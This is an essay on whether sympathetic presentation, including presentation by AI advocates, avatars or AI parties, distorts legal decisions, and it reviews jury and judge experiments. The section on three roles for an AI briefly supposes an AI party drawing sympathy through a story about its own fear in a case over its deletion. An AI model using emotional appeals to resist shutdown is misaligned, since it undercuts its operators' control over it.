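# Sympathetic presentation by AI and the fairness of legal and administrative decisions

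## Deciding what counts as distortion

Courts and tribunals settle disputes by applying law to evidence, but the people deciding also see and hear the parties, and sometimes come to feel for one of them. Sympathetic presentation means the words, voice, face or story that produce that feeling, whether or not the law makes it relevant. Trial lawyers have long relied on it. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015), an article on emotion in judging, quotes the American defence lawyer Clarence Darrow, who said a trial lawyer's main job was to make the jury like the client. AI systems can now write a plea, voice it and give it a face, which raises the question of whether they could use sympathy to change results that law and evidence ought to settle.

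Distortion is a change in outcome that an extralegal factor causes while the law and evidence stay the same. Extralegal factors are features of a case that should not, under the law, affect the decision, such as a defendant's looks. Many other changes in outcome are unobjectionable. For example, a judge who shortens a sentence after learning that the offender grew up with violent parents may be applying the law correctly.

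### Who decides, and what they decide

In a jury trial, the jurors and the judge decide different questions. The Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026) contains model speeches that federal judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware can give to jurors. The judge tells the jurors that they alone decide what happened, that the judge decides the law, and that they must follow that law "whether you agree with it or not". In a criminal case the jurors decide guilt, and in a civil case they decide liability, meaning whether the defendant is legally responsible for a harm. The judge usually decides the sentence, though American juries commonly choose between death and prison in capital cases. Many trials have no jury, and then the judge decides the facts too.

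Other people never go to court and deal with the law through administrative adjudication, in which agencies and tribunals decide individual claims. An official may decide whether a claimant gets a disability benefit or an asylum seeker gets refugee status. There is no jury, and the same official often finds the facts, interprets the statute and decides the outcome. The claimant may well be a self-represented litigant, meaning one without a lawyer.

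One person can have all these tasks, so whether an official may feel sympathy depends on the question they are answering at that moment.

### Unlawful and lawful sympathy

Sympathy has no lawful part in deciding whether an act occurred. In criminal trials, New Mexico judges tell jurors that neither sympathy nor prejudice should influence their verdict (New Mexico Supreme Court, *Jury sole judge of facts; sympathy or prejudice not to influence verdict*, 2025). Jurors in federal courts in the western states must put aside "personal likes or dislikes, sympathy, prejudice, fear, public opinion, or biases" (Ninth Circuit, *Duties of Jury to Find Facts and Follow Law*, 2024).

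The same goes for what a statute means. Federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". Wistrich and colleagues point out that a legal ruling based on sympathy for one litigant can do damage beyond the case because it sets a precedent. They quote Denny Chin, a federal appeals judge, who wrote that empathy should play no role in determining what the law is. In the same essay, he goes on to defend empathy at sentencing, and the two positions are reasonably consistent.

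The law makes room for sympathy mainly in sentencing. Defendants offer mitigation, facts about themselves or the offence that support a lighter punishment. Victims or their families may describe what the crime did to them in a victim impact statement. Presidents and governors can also grant mercy through pardons. Hardship can be a legal requirement too. American immigration judges may cancel the deportation of some long-term residents if it would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to a close relative who is a citizen or permanent resident, so a judge has to consider suffering to apply the statute.

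The U.S. Supreme Court set the best-known limit on this permission in *California v. Brown* (1987). Albert Brown had raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl. At the sentencing phase of his capital trial, he called 13 witnesses and asked the jury for mercy. The judge then told the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or the views of the public. The California Supreme Court overturned the death sentence because it thought the instruction steered jurors away from the sympathetic side of Brown's evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that a reasonable juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy not based on the evidence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that a sentence should reflect a "reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime.

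Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that nothing in the instruction told jurors to separate "tethered" from "untethered" sympathy, and that defendants offer evidence of a wretched childhood precisely to evoke sympathy. He seems right about the wording, which few laypeople would read as the majority did. The distinction itself holds despite the bad drafting. Sympathy is lawful when it responds to a fact that the law lets the decision-maker weigh. In *Saffle v. Parks* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court followed O'Connor's formula and allowed states to require a reasoned moral response rather than one based on jurors' whims.

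Lawyers and jurors do not apply this line evenly. Bandes (2016) observes in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in the Law?* that they tend to call sympathy for a defendant emotional and sympathy for a victim natural. She cites an account of a capital jury whose members berated a juror for feeling for the defendant and told her to feel for the victim and his family instead. She also objects that the standard instructions single out sympathy and omit anger and disgust, which jurors in death penalty cases also feel. This objection is only partly fair, since the instruction in *Brown* covered passion and prejudice and the Ninth Circuit's instruction covers dislikes. But it does mean that anyone looking for distortion has to look for hostility towards one party as well as pity for the other.

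### A working test

The definition of distortion translates into a procedure: hold the law and the evidence constant, change only the presentation, and see whether the outcome changes. Nobody can run a real trial twice, so researchers give one group of decision-makers version A of a case and a comparable group version B. Suppose 600 of 1,000 jurors convict on version A and 480 of 1,000 on version B. In symbols, with L for the law and E for the evidence,

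D = P(convict | L, E, A) − P(convict | L, E, B) = 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12.

If only an extralegal factor separates the two versions, the distortion is 12 percentage points.

In a hypothetical case, a delivery driver named Marta hits a cyclist at a junction. The cyclist remembers Marta's light as red, Marta remembers it as green, and a bystander is unsure. Prosecutors charge her with dangerous driving. In version A, the jurors learn only her age and job. In version B, they also learn that she is raising two children alone and supporting a sick father. The jurors have to decide whether the light was red, and her family circumstances have no bearing on that, so if fewer of them convict in version B, the difference is distortion.

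Now suppose the jury convicts, and the law lets the judge weigh the effect of prison on an offender's dependants. A lighter sentence in version B is no longer distortion, because the versions differ in what they tell the judge about the children and the father, which the judge may now lawfully consider. A test for distortion in the sentence would have to tell both groups of judges about the family and vary only how the information is presented. For example, one group could read a paragraph in a report while the other watches a film of Marta at home.

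If the film leads to a lighter sentence, the reason may be that it conveyed real information about how much the children depend on Marta, or it may be her face and the music. The test cannot show which unless someone varies these elements separately, for instance by keeping every scene and changing only Marta's looks.

The same problem can arise at trial, where the Third Circuit instructions allow jurors to consider "the witness's manner while testifying" when they decide whom to believe. Voice and bearing are therefore partly evidence, and a researcher who changes them has to explain why the change should not matter. A difference in outcome between two versions also does not show which outcome was right. No presentation is neutral, and a flat, badly organised form can make a strong claim look weak. A claimant who then gets help and wins has not necessarily distorted anything.

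### Probative value and unfair prejudice

When a party offers evidence at trial, the judge has to guess how it will affect the jury, because there is no time for an experiment. Evidence law has two terms for this assessment. Probative value is how much the evidence helps to prove a fact that matters to the decision. Unfair prejudice is its tendency to produce a decision on an improper basis, often an emotional one.

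Under Federal Rule of Evidence 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value, so close calls go in favour of admission. The drafters' note advises judges to consider whether a warning to the jury would work and whether the party could prove the same point another way.

Evidence that damages a party's case is not unfairly prejudicial for that reason alone. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court was concerned with evidence that lures jurors into finding guilt on an improper basis rather than on "proof specific to the offense charged". The committee that drafted the related rule on character evidence had a similar worry, and quoted a Californian law reform body on the temptation to reward the good man and punish the bad one whatever the evidence shows.

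At Marta's trial, her father's illness does not help to prove what colour the light was, so the judge can exclude it without any balancing. A photograph of the cyclist's shattered leg is harder to rule on. It may help to prove how fast the van was going, but it will probably also make the jurors want to hold somebody responsible. The judge has to estimate that risk beforehand, whereas distortion can be measured only after people have decided.

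### The dispute over emotion in judging

Most judges say that feelings play no part in their rulings. Wistrich and colleagues give examples. At her Senate confirmation hearing, Elena Kagan was asked whether a judge may ever rely on feelings, even in a very close case, and answered that "it's law all the way down". Antonin Scalia and a co-author warned advocates that appeals to judges' emotions were misguided. Some Supreme Court justices have doubted that judges are so detached, including Robert Jackson, who grouped dispassionate judges with Santa Claus and Easter bunnies.

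Brennan, who dissented in *Brown*, went further and defended emotion. In a lecture published as *Reason, Passion, and "The Progress of the Law"* (1988), he called sensitivity to one's "intuitive and passionate responses" both inevitable and desirable in a judge. He wanted judges to examine their passions in an internal dialogue, as critically as they would any argument, rather than simply obey them.

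Brennan's own example was *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which his opinion required officials to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare payments. He later wrote that the decision could be seen as "injecting passion" into a system that abstract rationality had led astray. Law & Liberty's *Brennan's Best or the Court's Worst?* objects that this attitude belittles the formal reasoning that protects the rule of law, and that the opinion blurs the line between private property and government benefits. Henderson (1988), in *The Dialogue of Heart and Head*, sides with Brennan and argues that emotion is more open to abuse when judges deny it than when they recognise it. She also records the opposite fear, that talk of passion will leave too little "cool, critical thinking" before judges act.

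*Goldberg* is a poor example of favouritism because it gave welfare recipients the same right to a hearing whether or not anyone liked them. Empathy helped to shape this general rule, but the rule would presumably have been the same if an appealing recipient had been surly instead. One can accept Brennan's defence of passion and still object when a surly recipient loses a case that an appealing one would win on the same evidence.

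Terry Maroney, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, disputes the framing. Her paper *Why Choose?* (2015) replies to Wistrich and colleagues, whose experiments found that judges ruled more favourably for likeable litigants on legal questions where liking should not matter. She accepts that result, but thinks it demonstrates the affect heuristic, which means judging by a quick feeling of like or dislike instead of analysing. Emotion covers far more than that. An emotion has a trigger and includes a judgment about the trigger, which may be accurate or mistaken. People can often name what they feel, reflect on it and regulate it.

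Maroney's example is a judge who must sentence a drug addict for fraud. The man sincerely wants to recover, and drug treatment is much better outside prison than inside. If he goes to prison, his children will enter an underfunded foster care system. His victim is an elderly widow who lost her home and has given a harrowing statement. A conscientious judge will feel several emotions at once, each for a reason, and they can't be reduced to an overall liking or disliking. Maroney concludes that "heart or head" is a false choice, and that experiments on liking cannot show that all judicial emotion is error.

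The two sides also disagree about whether other judges shared Brennan's views. Wistrich and colleagues could find no other judge who endorsed them. Maroney names several who gave emotion some role, including Benjamin Cardozo, Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, who thought good judging required emotion where the law leaves more than one reasonable answer.

There is less disagreement about the narrower question of what counts as distortion. Maroney, too, wants judges to notice and question their likes and dislikes. The working test does not depend on whether anyone felt emotion. A judge distorts the result by favouring the better-dressed litigant, even if he does so coolly. Grieving for both families does not distort it if the judge gives their losses the weight that the law allows.

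### Three roles for an AI

An AI can enter a case as an advocate, a witness or a party. As an advocate, it writes or argues for somebody. It may draft a single letter, or it may work as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, such as gathering medical records, filing a disability claim and answering the agency's questions. As a witness, it speaks in place of a person who saw or suffered something. It would typically do this through an AI avatar, a synthetic face and voice that speaks a script. A dead man's family played one at the Arizona sentencing in *State v. Horcasitas* (2025). As a party, the AI is itself the subject of the decision, which might be whether its operator may delete it or whether it has legal standing.

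When an AI advocate or witness presents a human sympathetically, the sympathy goes to the claimant or victim, and existing law more or less settles how far that person's suffering counts. But when an AI party attracts sympathy itself, perhaps through a warm voice or a story about its own fear, a court would have to ask whether the machine has any legal interest to weigh. If it has none, sympathy for it is an extralegal factor, even if the feeling turns out to be morally well founded.

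Avatars can make this distinction harder to draw, because a viewer may warm to the synthetic face more than to the person it depicts. Researchers could test for this by keeping the script the same and comparing the avatar with at least two alternatives, a relative reading the words aloud and a less appealing synthetic face.

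## Estimating the effect on jurors

How much an AI could gain by making people sympathize with a party depends on how much sympathy already affects decisions. Researchers have studied jurors more than any other group, mostly in experiments where mock jurors read or watch a simulated case and then give a verdict or a sentence. These experiments can vary how likeable the defendant is while keeping the rest of the case the same, which studies of real trials can't do. But mock jurors' decisions have no consequences for a real defendant, so researchers also need evidence from real trials.

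### What judges made of surprising verdicts

The most famous estimate comes from Kalven and Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), which surveyed more than 500 judges about roughly 3,000 real criminal trials. For each trial, the judge reported the jury's verdict, the verdict he would have reached and, if the two differed, why he thought they did. Judge and jury agreed about 75% of the time. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient.

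Linder's *Juror Empathy and Race* attributes about 22% of the disagreements to sympathy for the defendant. Disagreements occurred in a quarter of the trials, so sympathy led to disagreement in roughly one trial in eighteen. The judges described some of these cases. One defendant, crippled by polio, came in on crutches and wept on the stand. An alleged tax evader had lost his home to a fire, and then his son and a leg, and the judge thought the jury had pardoned him. In another trial, four jurors cried along with the defendant's wife.

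These are guesses about other people's minds, though, and judges are mediocre guessers. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) used a later survey that asked judges to predict the jury's verdict. They were right in 81% of 264 trials, but only 69% of the time when they expected an acquittal. If judges can't reliably predict acquittals, they are probably not much better at explaining them.

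Linder adds that a judge may attribute a verdict to sympathy when the jurors just read the evidence differently. They may have believed the weeping man. Farrell and Givelber describe a reanalysis of the original data in which Gastwirth and Sinclair found that judges tended to perceive sympathy when the defendant had no criminal record. A defendant may offer a clean record as evidence of good character, so some of what judges perceived as sympathy may have been lawful reasoning.

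Farrell and Givelber also examined jurors' own reports from 289 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C., in 2000 and 2001. On a scale from 1 to 7, jurors rated how much sympathy they had felt for the defendant and how much they had worried about what a conviction would do to him. The combined score averaged 2.98 in trials where the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted, and 3.32 in trials where both favoured conviction. If sympathy drove acquittals, the score should have been highest in the first group.

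These scores appear to contradict the judges' theory, but they may reflect how jurors felt about their votes rather than why they cast them. The jurors answered after the verdict, and it is hard to keep worrying about the consequences of a conviction one has just refused to vote for. Neither survey isolates the effect of sympathy, and the 22% is best read as judges' opinion of juries.

### What the experiments add up to

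In an early review of the mock-jury literature, *Effects of Defendants' and Victims' Characteristics on Jurors' Verdicts*, Dane and Wrightsman (1982) concluded that these characteristics had slight and inconsistent effects. Later researchers pooled the experiments in meta-analyses, which average results across studies. Mazzella and Feingold (1994) found that it generally helped a defendant to be physically attractive, female and of high social and economic status, although these advantages disappeared for some crimes. The victim's characteristics mattered little, except that defendants did worse when the victim was a woman.

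Mazzella and Feingold found no overall effect of a defendant's race on punishment, but the effect varied strongly with the type of crime. Mitchell and colleagues (2005) instead tested whether jurors treat defendants of another race more harshly than defendants of their own, and found a small but reliable bias of this kind. The two results are compatible. If white and Black jurors each favor defendants of their own race, the average effect across all jurors can be near zero even though the makeup of the jury still affects individual defendants.

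Mock-jury evidence from Devine and Caughlin (2014) likewise suggests that extralegal features of defendants and victims can bias judgments of guilt. Researchers often express such effects as correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

A small correlation can mean a noticeable difference in conviction rates. Suppose the correlation between a defendant's status and conviction is −.11, so that jurors convict higher-status defendants less often. Squared, this is about 1% of the variation in judgments. If half the defendants have high status and half have low status, and jurors convict half of all defendants, the size of the correlation equals the gap between the two groups' conviction rates. Jurors then convict 44.5% of high-status defendants and 55.5% of low-status ones, or 11 more people per hundred low-status defendants than per hundred high-status ones.

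This conversion depends on the 50% conviction rate. With equal groups and an overall conviction rate of p, the gap is

D = 2r√(p(1 − p)).

At the 70% conviction rate in Farrell and Givelber's trials, r = .11 means a gap of about 10 percentage points. At a 95% conviction rate, the gap is just under 5 points.

The conversion also treats all cases alike. Experimenters tend to write close cases, because nobody can detect a bias when every participant convicts. Real dockets also contain many clear cases. Juries in Farrell and Givelber's sample rated about half of their cases as close. If the 11-point gap appeared only in the close cases, the overall gap would be between 5 and 6 points.

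An average can even combine effects that run in opposite directions. MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, discusses an experiment by Sigall and Ostrove, whose participants sentenced a woman for either a burglary or a swindle worth $2,200. They gave the burglar a lighter sentence when she was attractive. The swindler had talked a middle-aged bachelor into a fake investment, and being attractive seemed, if anything, to lengthen her sentence, though that difference could have been chance.

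A bigger limitation for this question is that most of the pooled studies varied who the defendant was, including traits such as class or race, whereas an advocate, human or AI, can change only the story and how it is told. A preliminary meta-analysis by Park and Feigenson is more relevant because it covers the effect of emotion on mock jurors' judgments of legal responsibility. Maroney (2016), in *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*, summarises their estimate of that effect as modest to moderate.

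### How sympathy can move the standard of proof

MacCoun's dissertation contains an explanation of how sympathy could change a verdict without changing anybody's view of the evidence. A juror can make two mistakes, convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one. Call the felt cost of the first mistake C and the felt cost of the second A, and let p be the juror's probability that the defendant is guilty. The expected cost of convicting is (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of acquitting is pA. The juror convicts when convicting looks cheaper:

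(1 − p)C < pA, or equivalently p > C/(C + A).

In Marta's case, the jury must decide whether the delivery driver's light was red. A juror who knows only her age and job might feel that convicting her wrongly would be nine times as bad as wrongly acquitting her. The threshold for convicting her is then 9/(9 + 1) = .90. When the juror hears about the two children and the sick father, a wrongful conviction seems worse. The ratio rises to 19 to 1, and the threshold becomes 19/20 = .95.

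If the evidence leaves this juror 92% sure that the light was red, she would convict without hearing about the family but acquit after hearing about them, even though her belief about the light is the same. At 80% she would acquit either way, and at 98% she would convict either way. Hearing about the family changes her verdict only when her certainty falls between the two thresholds.

Sympathy for the cyclist raises A, the harm a juror sees in letting a guilty driver go. If A doubles from 1 to 2 while C stays at 9, the threshold falls to 9/11, or about .82, and a juror who is 85% sure of the driver's guilt now convicts. Sympathy for both sides can therefore leave the threshold roughly where it started.

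A threshold of .90 is close to what lawyers would want, and to the 10/11 implied by Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty men should go free before one innocent man suffers. Jurors may use a lower threshold. In research that MacCoun reviews, judges and students put the minimum probability for a conviction at .89 on average, and members of a jury pool put it at .79. Researchers who inferred the threshold indirectly from mock jurors' answers mostly got lower figures, including one range of .70 to .74.

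This matters because sympathy can raise a low threshold further than a high one. Doubling C moves a juror who starts at .90 to about .95, but it moves one who starts at .75 to .86, so the range of cases in which the verdict could change is more than twice as wide. In a civil trial, where the threshold should be near .50, the same doubling would raise it to .67. These figures are calculations, not experimental results, but they suggest that civil defendants and claimants may be more exposed to distortion than the textbook criminal example implies.

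The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. According to MacCoun, Kerr found that mock jurors required less proof against an alleged car thief when the victim was attractive and had taken precautions against theft. MacCoun ran his own mock car-theft trial with 321 participants and photographs of more and less attractive people. The defendant's looks had no detectable effect on individual verdicts. But when participants deliberated in groups of two to four, the groups convicted the attractive defendant less often, and MacCoun's estimates suggested that they required more proof to convict him. This fits the theory, although some psychologists had expected deliberation to reduce bias.

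Other researchers think that bias also affects how jurors assess the evidence. A juror who likes a witness may find him more believable, which changes p as well as the threshold. Both effects probably occur. The difference matters in practice because a juror who has only become more cautious can still describe the evidence accurately, while one who now believes a weak alibi cannot.

### Close cases and the liberation hypothesis

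Kalven and Zeisel's earlier liberation hypothesis holds that when the evidence is close, jurors are free to follow their sentiments instead of the law. The threshold model leads to much the same prediction without assuming that jurors knowingly depart from the law.

Some findings from real cases support the hypothesis. Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, studied 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis because they found earlier tests of it "mixed and nonpersuasive". Farrell and Givelber summarise the study as finding that sentiment influenced jurors only in the cases where the evidence was closest. They also cite Baldus, Woodworth and Pulaski, who found that in Georgia the victim's race predicted a death sentence only when the evidence was neither especially strong nor especially weak. Linder attributes this to mostly white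 jurors finding it easier to feel for the families of white victims. Other researchers, however, have found racial disparities in decisions to seek the death penalty even where the case was clear.

Eisenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, found a related pattern in the four-city survey that Farrell and Givelber later used. Judges were more inclined than juries to convict when the evidence was moderately strong. This does not prove that sympathy causes the difference, since jurors might require more evidence than judges do.

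Farrell and Givelber's own test gave the hypothesis only partial support. In cases that the judge considered close, juries that thought the law unfair were more likely to acquit against the judge's view. A defendant's clean record had a similar effect, but it mattered in clear cases too. Juries acquitted in 53% of the cases they rated as close and in only 8% of the rest. This difference does not strongly confirm the hypothesis, because juries rated the cases after reaching their verdicts, and a jury that has just acquitted is unlikely to report that the evidence strongly favoured the prosecution.

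According to Farrell and Givelber, a field study by Devine and colleagues found that pretrial publicity and the severity of the charge affected verdicts when the prosecution's evidence was weak or ambiguous. The defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect at any strength of evidence. So there is decent support for the idea that extralegal factors matter most in close cases, but less support for the idea that sympathy in particular does.

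### Statements by victims and defendants

*Balancing Emotional Scales* (Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki, 2025) reports three studies that come closest to directly testing sympathetic presentation. American states introduced laws allowing victim impact statements in different years, so the first study could compare real sentences before and after each state's change. It used 918,152 prison records from 21 states, covering people who entered the data between 1983 and 2009 with a single offence of robbery, rape or assault.

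The researchers detected no change for any of the three crimes after allowing for age, sex, race, criminal history, year and state. The data were at least 75 times more likely under a model that left out the change in law than under one that included it.

They then ran an experiment with 183 online participants, who read a fictional police report of a car burglary and assault. The defendant was already guilty, and the participants only had to choose a sentence. Some read nothing else. Others also read a statement in which the victim described his terror and later anxiety, or one in which the defendant explained himself and expressed remorse, or both. The researchers repeated the experiment with 233 new participants after registering their predictions in advance. The average sentences, in years, were:

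| Participants read | First experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Police report only | 4.18 | 4.53 |
| Report and victim's statement | 6.27 | 3.95 |
| Report and defendant's statement | 2.36 | 2.52 |
| Report and both statements | 3.22 | 2.96 |

On its own, the defendant's statement cut the average sentence by about 44% in both experiments. The victim's statement appeared to add two years in the first experiment, partly because a few participants in that group gave very severe sentences, up to 40 years. In the second experiment it shortened sentences, if anything. When the researchers pooled the experiments, they found a clear effect of the defendant's statement, about half a standard deviation, and no reliable effect of the victim's.

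Kahhale and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what they call empathic defaults. Participants already felt strongly for the victim after reading only the police report, so his statement added little, but they felt little for the defendant until they heard from him. In the first experiment, participants also rated how fully human the defendant seemed, and the average rose from 72% with the report alone to 92% with his statement. The statistical evidence that seeing him as more human led to a shorter sentence was weak in the first experiment and absent in the replication.

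The explanation is plausible, but the two statements differed in more than whose side they came from. The victim's was twice as negative on an overall measure of tone, and only one statement contained remorse. The researchers counted emotional words and found no significant difference between the statements, but that does not make them equally persuasive. A different pair of statements might have produced a different asymmetry.

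More importantly, the 44% is not an estimate of distortion. Sentencers are usually allowed to consider remorse, and the experiments did not separate whether the defendant was remorseful from how movingly he expressed it.

### What the null result can rule out

The archival finding is easy to overread because, as Kahhale and colleagues acknowledge, they did not know whether a victim had given a statement in any particular case. They measured how sentences changed when the law changed, which averages any effect of statements over cases with and without them. Suppose victims spoke in a fifth of robbery cases and each statement lengthened the sentence by 10%. The average sentence would then rise by 2%. That is almost exactly what the researchers estimated for robbery, if their coefficient is read as a proportional change, and they rightly treated so small a change as indistinguishable from zero.

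The records also cover only people in prison. If a statement persuades a judge to impose a short prison term instead of probation, that term enters the data and lowers the average sentence. Harsher treatment could therefore look like no change, or even leniency.

The sample is also not quite as informative as its 918,152 records suggest. Each state changed its law once, so there were only 21 changes to learn from, and legislators were rewriting other sentencing laws during the same decades. The study is evidence against the fear that victim impact laws would raise prison terms generally, but it doesn't show whether a harrowing statement lengthens the sentence in the case where someone delivers it. Because judges choose most sentences for these crimes, the study is also only indirect evidence about jurors.

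### Mock trials and real courts

Researchers have occasionally found sizeable effects in real courtrooms too. Stewart (1980), in *Defendant's Attractiveness as a Factor in the Outcome of Criminal Trials*, sent observers to criminal trials in Pennsylvania between 1975 and 1977. They watched each defendant for half an hour and rated him on nine scales, which mixed attractiveness with items such as posture and neatness. The study had complete data for 73 defendants.

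More attractive defendants received shorter sentences, with a correlation of −.40. Attractive defendants also tended to face less serious charges, and controlling for this reduced the correlation to −.29. However, Stewart did not control for criminal records, and he left out six defendants with sentences of 99 years or more, most of whom were more attractive than average.

Attractiveness had almost no correlation with conviction (−.08), but the sample of 73 defendants was too small to rule out a real effect. The margin of error runs from about −.30 to .15, and a researcher would need around 650 trials to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as .11. The result is therefore only weak support for Stewart's view that people who believe in impartial juries should be reassured. The contrast between sentences and verdicts is still suggestive, because judges did most of the sentencing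 in Pennsylvania.

The effect of race is even harder to isolate in real cases. Nonwhite defendants in Stewart's sample received longer sentences, but they also faced more serious charges, and the difference disappeared once he controlled for the seriousness of the charges. Gilbert and colleagues (2024) note that meta-analyses of real court data disagree about race, possibly because race and economic status are so closely linked. This difficulty is a good reason to run experiments, even though they are artificial.

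Some experiments are more artificial than they need to be. In *The relationship between facial attractiveness and perceived guilt across types of crime*, Kramer, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) point out that many researchers compare one attractive photograph with one unattractive one, so any result may be specific to those two faces. Their own study paired silent five-second clips of 60 men testifying in real courtrooms with short descriptions of real crimes. The 83 participants who judged guilt showed no clear bias for or against attractive men. But they saw only a face and a sentence or two about the crime, with no evidence, so this was closer to a test of first impressions than of verdicts.

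Maroney explains why laboratory estimates could be too high or too low. Real jurors sit through hours of dull testimony about sightlines and road layouts, which dilutes any one emotional moment. They may see a sympathetic defendant and gruesome evidence on the same day. They also deliberate, hear instructions to set emotion aside, and know that their decision counts. On the other hand, a paragraph on a screen cannot produce what jurors feel when a badly injured person is sitting a few metres away. Feelings can also build on one another. A juror who decides that a company caused an injury might grow angry at it and then judge the damage to be more severe.

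Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of these influences. For verdicts, the experiments suggest a modest or moderate effect, probably concentrated in close cases, and the studies of real juries are too small or too indirect to confirm or exclude it. Effects on sentences may be larger, but in sentencing, distortion is much harder to distinguish from lawful mercy. Whatever the size of these effects, juries decide few disputes. According to Maroney, about 98% of American civil cases and 95% of criminal cases end without any trial.

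## Estimating the effect on judges

Judges make most court decisions because so few disputes reach a jury. They rule on motions before trial, try cases alone and impose nearly all sentences. They should also be harder to sway than jurors, since they have legal training, years of practice and a duty to disregard how much they like the parties. Researchers have tested this on real judges, mostly with hypothetical cases.

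### Six invented cases

Wistrich and colleagues collected their data between 2008 and 2013 while giving talks with vague titles at training conferences for American and Canadian judges. Before each talk, they asked the audience to decide a few one-page cases anonymously. Each case had at least two versions, and each judge received one at random without knowing about the others. About 1,800 judges took part, most of them trial judges.

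In the largest experiment, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man had forged an identification document when he pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport. If so, he would face a longer sentence or, in the state courts, up to 180 days in prison before his deportation. Half the judges read that he was a father trying to pay for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. The others read that he had come to track down someone who had stolen money from a drug cartel.

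Although the man's reason for entering the country had no bearing on the legal question, 44% of the judges ruled against the father and 60% against the man working for a cartel. This gap of 16 percentage points (with a margin of error of about 9 points either way) fits the definition of distortion. It was 13 points among newly appointed judges and 16 among experienced ones, so time on the bench did not seem to reduce the gap.

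The federal judges in the sample also chose a sentence, and in doing so they could lawfully consider the man's motive. On average, they gave the father shorter sentences, regardless of how they had ruled on the forgery. Sympathy may still have affected their legal rulings, even though they could act on it in the sentence. Among these judges, 49% found forgery in the father's case and 63% in the other case. That gap is close to the one in the whole sample, but with about 100 judges it could be due to chance.

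In another experiment, 231 Minnesota judges considered a city's policy of strip-searching everyone who entered the general population of its jail. Officers had searched the plaintiff in a hallway and left him or her naked in a cold room for two hours. The claim was a facial challenge, which required the judges to rule on the policy as it applied to everyone, so the plaintiff's identity should not have mattered. But 84% of judges ruled for the plaintiff when she was a 19-year-old student arrested at a protest over tuition fees, compared with 50% when he was an armed robber who had attacked a liquor-store clerk with a razor blade.

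Other judges read that the same two people were suing on behalf of a whole class of plaintiffs. Support for the student fell to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at about half. The gap therefore shrank from 34 points to 14, though the evidence for this change is marginal (p = 0.07). Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the class action reminded judges of the other people in the jail, most of whom the judges imagined as more like the robber.

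In this summary of all six experiments, the more appealing party comes first.

| Case | Judges | What differed | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigration | 508 | Father of a sick child, or cartel's man | Visa counts as forgery | 44% and 60% |
| Medical marijuana | 138 | Accountant dying of cancer, or 19-year-old on probation with mild seizures | Charge dismissed | 84% and 54% |
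| Strip search | 231 | Student, or armed robber | Policy unconstitutional | 84% and 50% alone; 65% and 51% for a class |
| Credit card debt | 201 | Debtor who nursed a sick mother, or went on a spring-break trip | Debt cancelled | 52% and 32% |
| Narcotics search | 366 | Marijuana in a worker's locker, or heroin | Evidence admitted | 44% and 55% |
| Environmental pollution | 391 | Polluter from the judge's state, or from another state | Median punitive damages | $1 million and $1.5 million |

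Specialist knowledge did not reliably protect judges from the influence of sympathy. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically. But judges of New York City's criminal court dismissed the charge against the dying accountant 81% of the time and against the teenager only 38% of the time, the widest gap in any group. The bankruptcy judges' decisions shifted by 20 points on a type of question they decide all the time.

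### What the six cases leave open

The credit card result is less convincing than some of the others, because part of the 20 points could reflect a lawful inference about the debtor's intentions. The judges had to decide whether she had committed fraud by borrowing money she knew she could not repay. Wistrich and colleagues concede that a judge might reasonably think a woman who looks after her mother is less likely to do that.

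The narcotics case provides weaker evidence. New York City's administrative law judges showed no effect, so for later groups the researchers made the crime in the heroin version more serious by raising the value of the drugs from $4,000 to $15,000 and adding a list of contacts at a local high school. The difference among all the judges was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), though the p-value fell to 0.04 when the researchers left out the first group. Judges may also have been responding to the danger of freeing a dealer rather than to their dislike of him.

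In the pollution case, the size of the effect depends on which figure is used. *Emotional Influences on Judges*, the researchers' own popular summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Minnesota judges awarded 50% more against a polluter from Wisconsin. That matches the medians for all three states combined. For Minnesota alone, the median award rose by 75% but the average by only 5%. This experiment is also about loyalty to one's own state more than sympathy.

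That leaves the immigration, marijuana and strip-search cases as the best evidence. The contrasts in these cases were extreme, the legal questions were almost evenly balanced, and the judges had only two options, whereas a judge in a real case could convict the dying accountant and suspend his sentence. These features probably make the gaps larger than in ordinary cases. On the other hand, the judges saw no faces or photographs, and they did not have to decide what had happened, the task in which Wistrich and colleagues expect emotion to matter most. They also expect that emotion would have influenced jurors more than judges, but they did not give jurors the same cases.

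Maroney objects that liking someone is only a small part of emotion. This limits what we can conclude from these experiments about emotion in general, but not about distortion. A more important gap is that every experiment changed who the party was or what the party had done, and none kept the facts the same while changing how well someone told them. The results suggest that an advocate, human or AI, should make sure the judge hears about the sick daughter, but they do not show whether a moving paragraph about her would work better than a plain one.

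### Longer experiments on fewer judges

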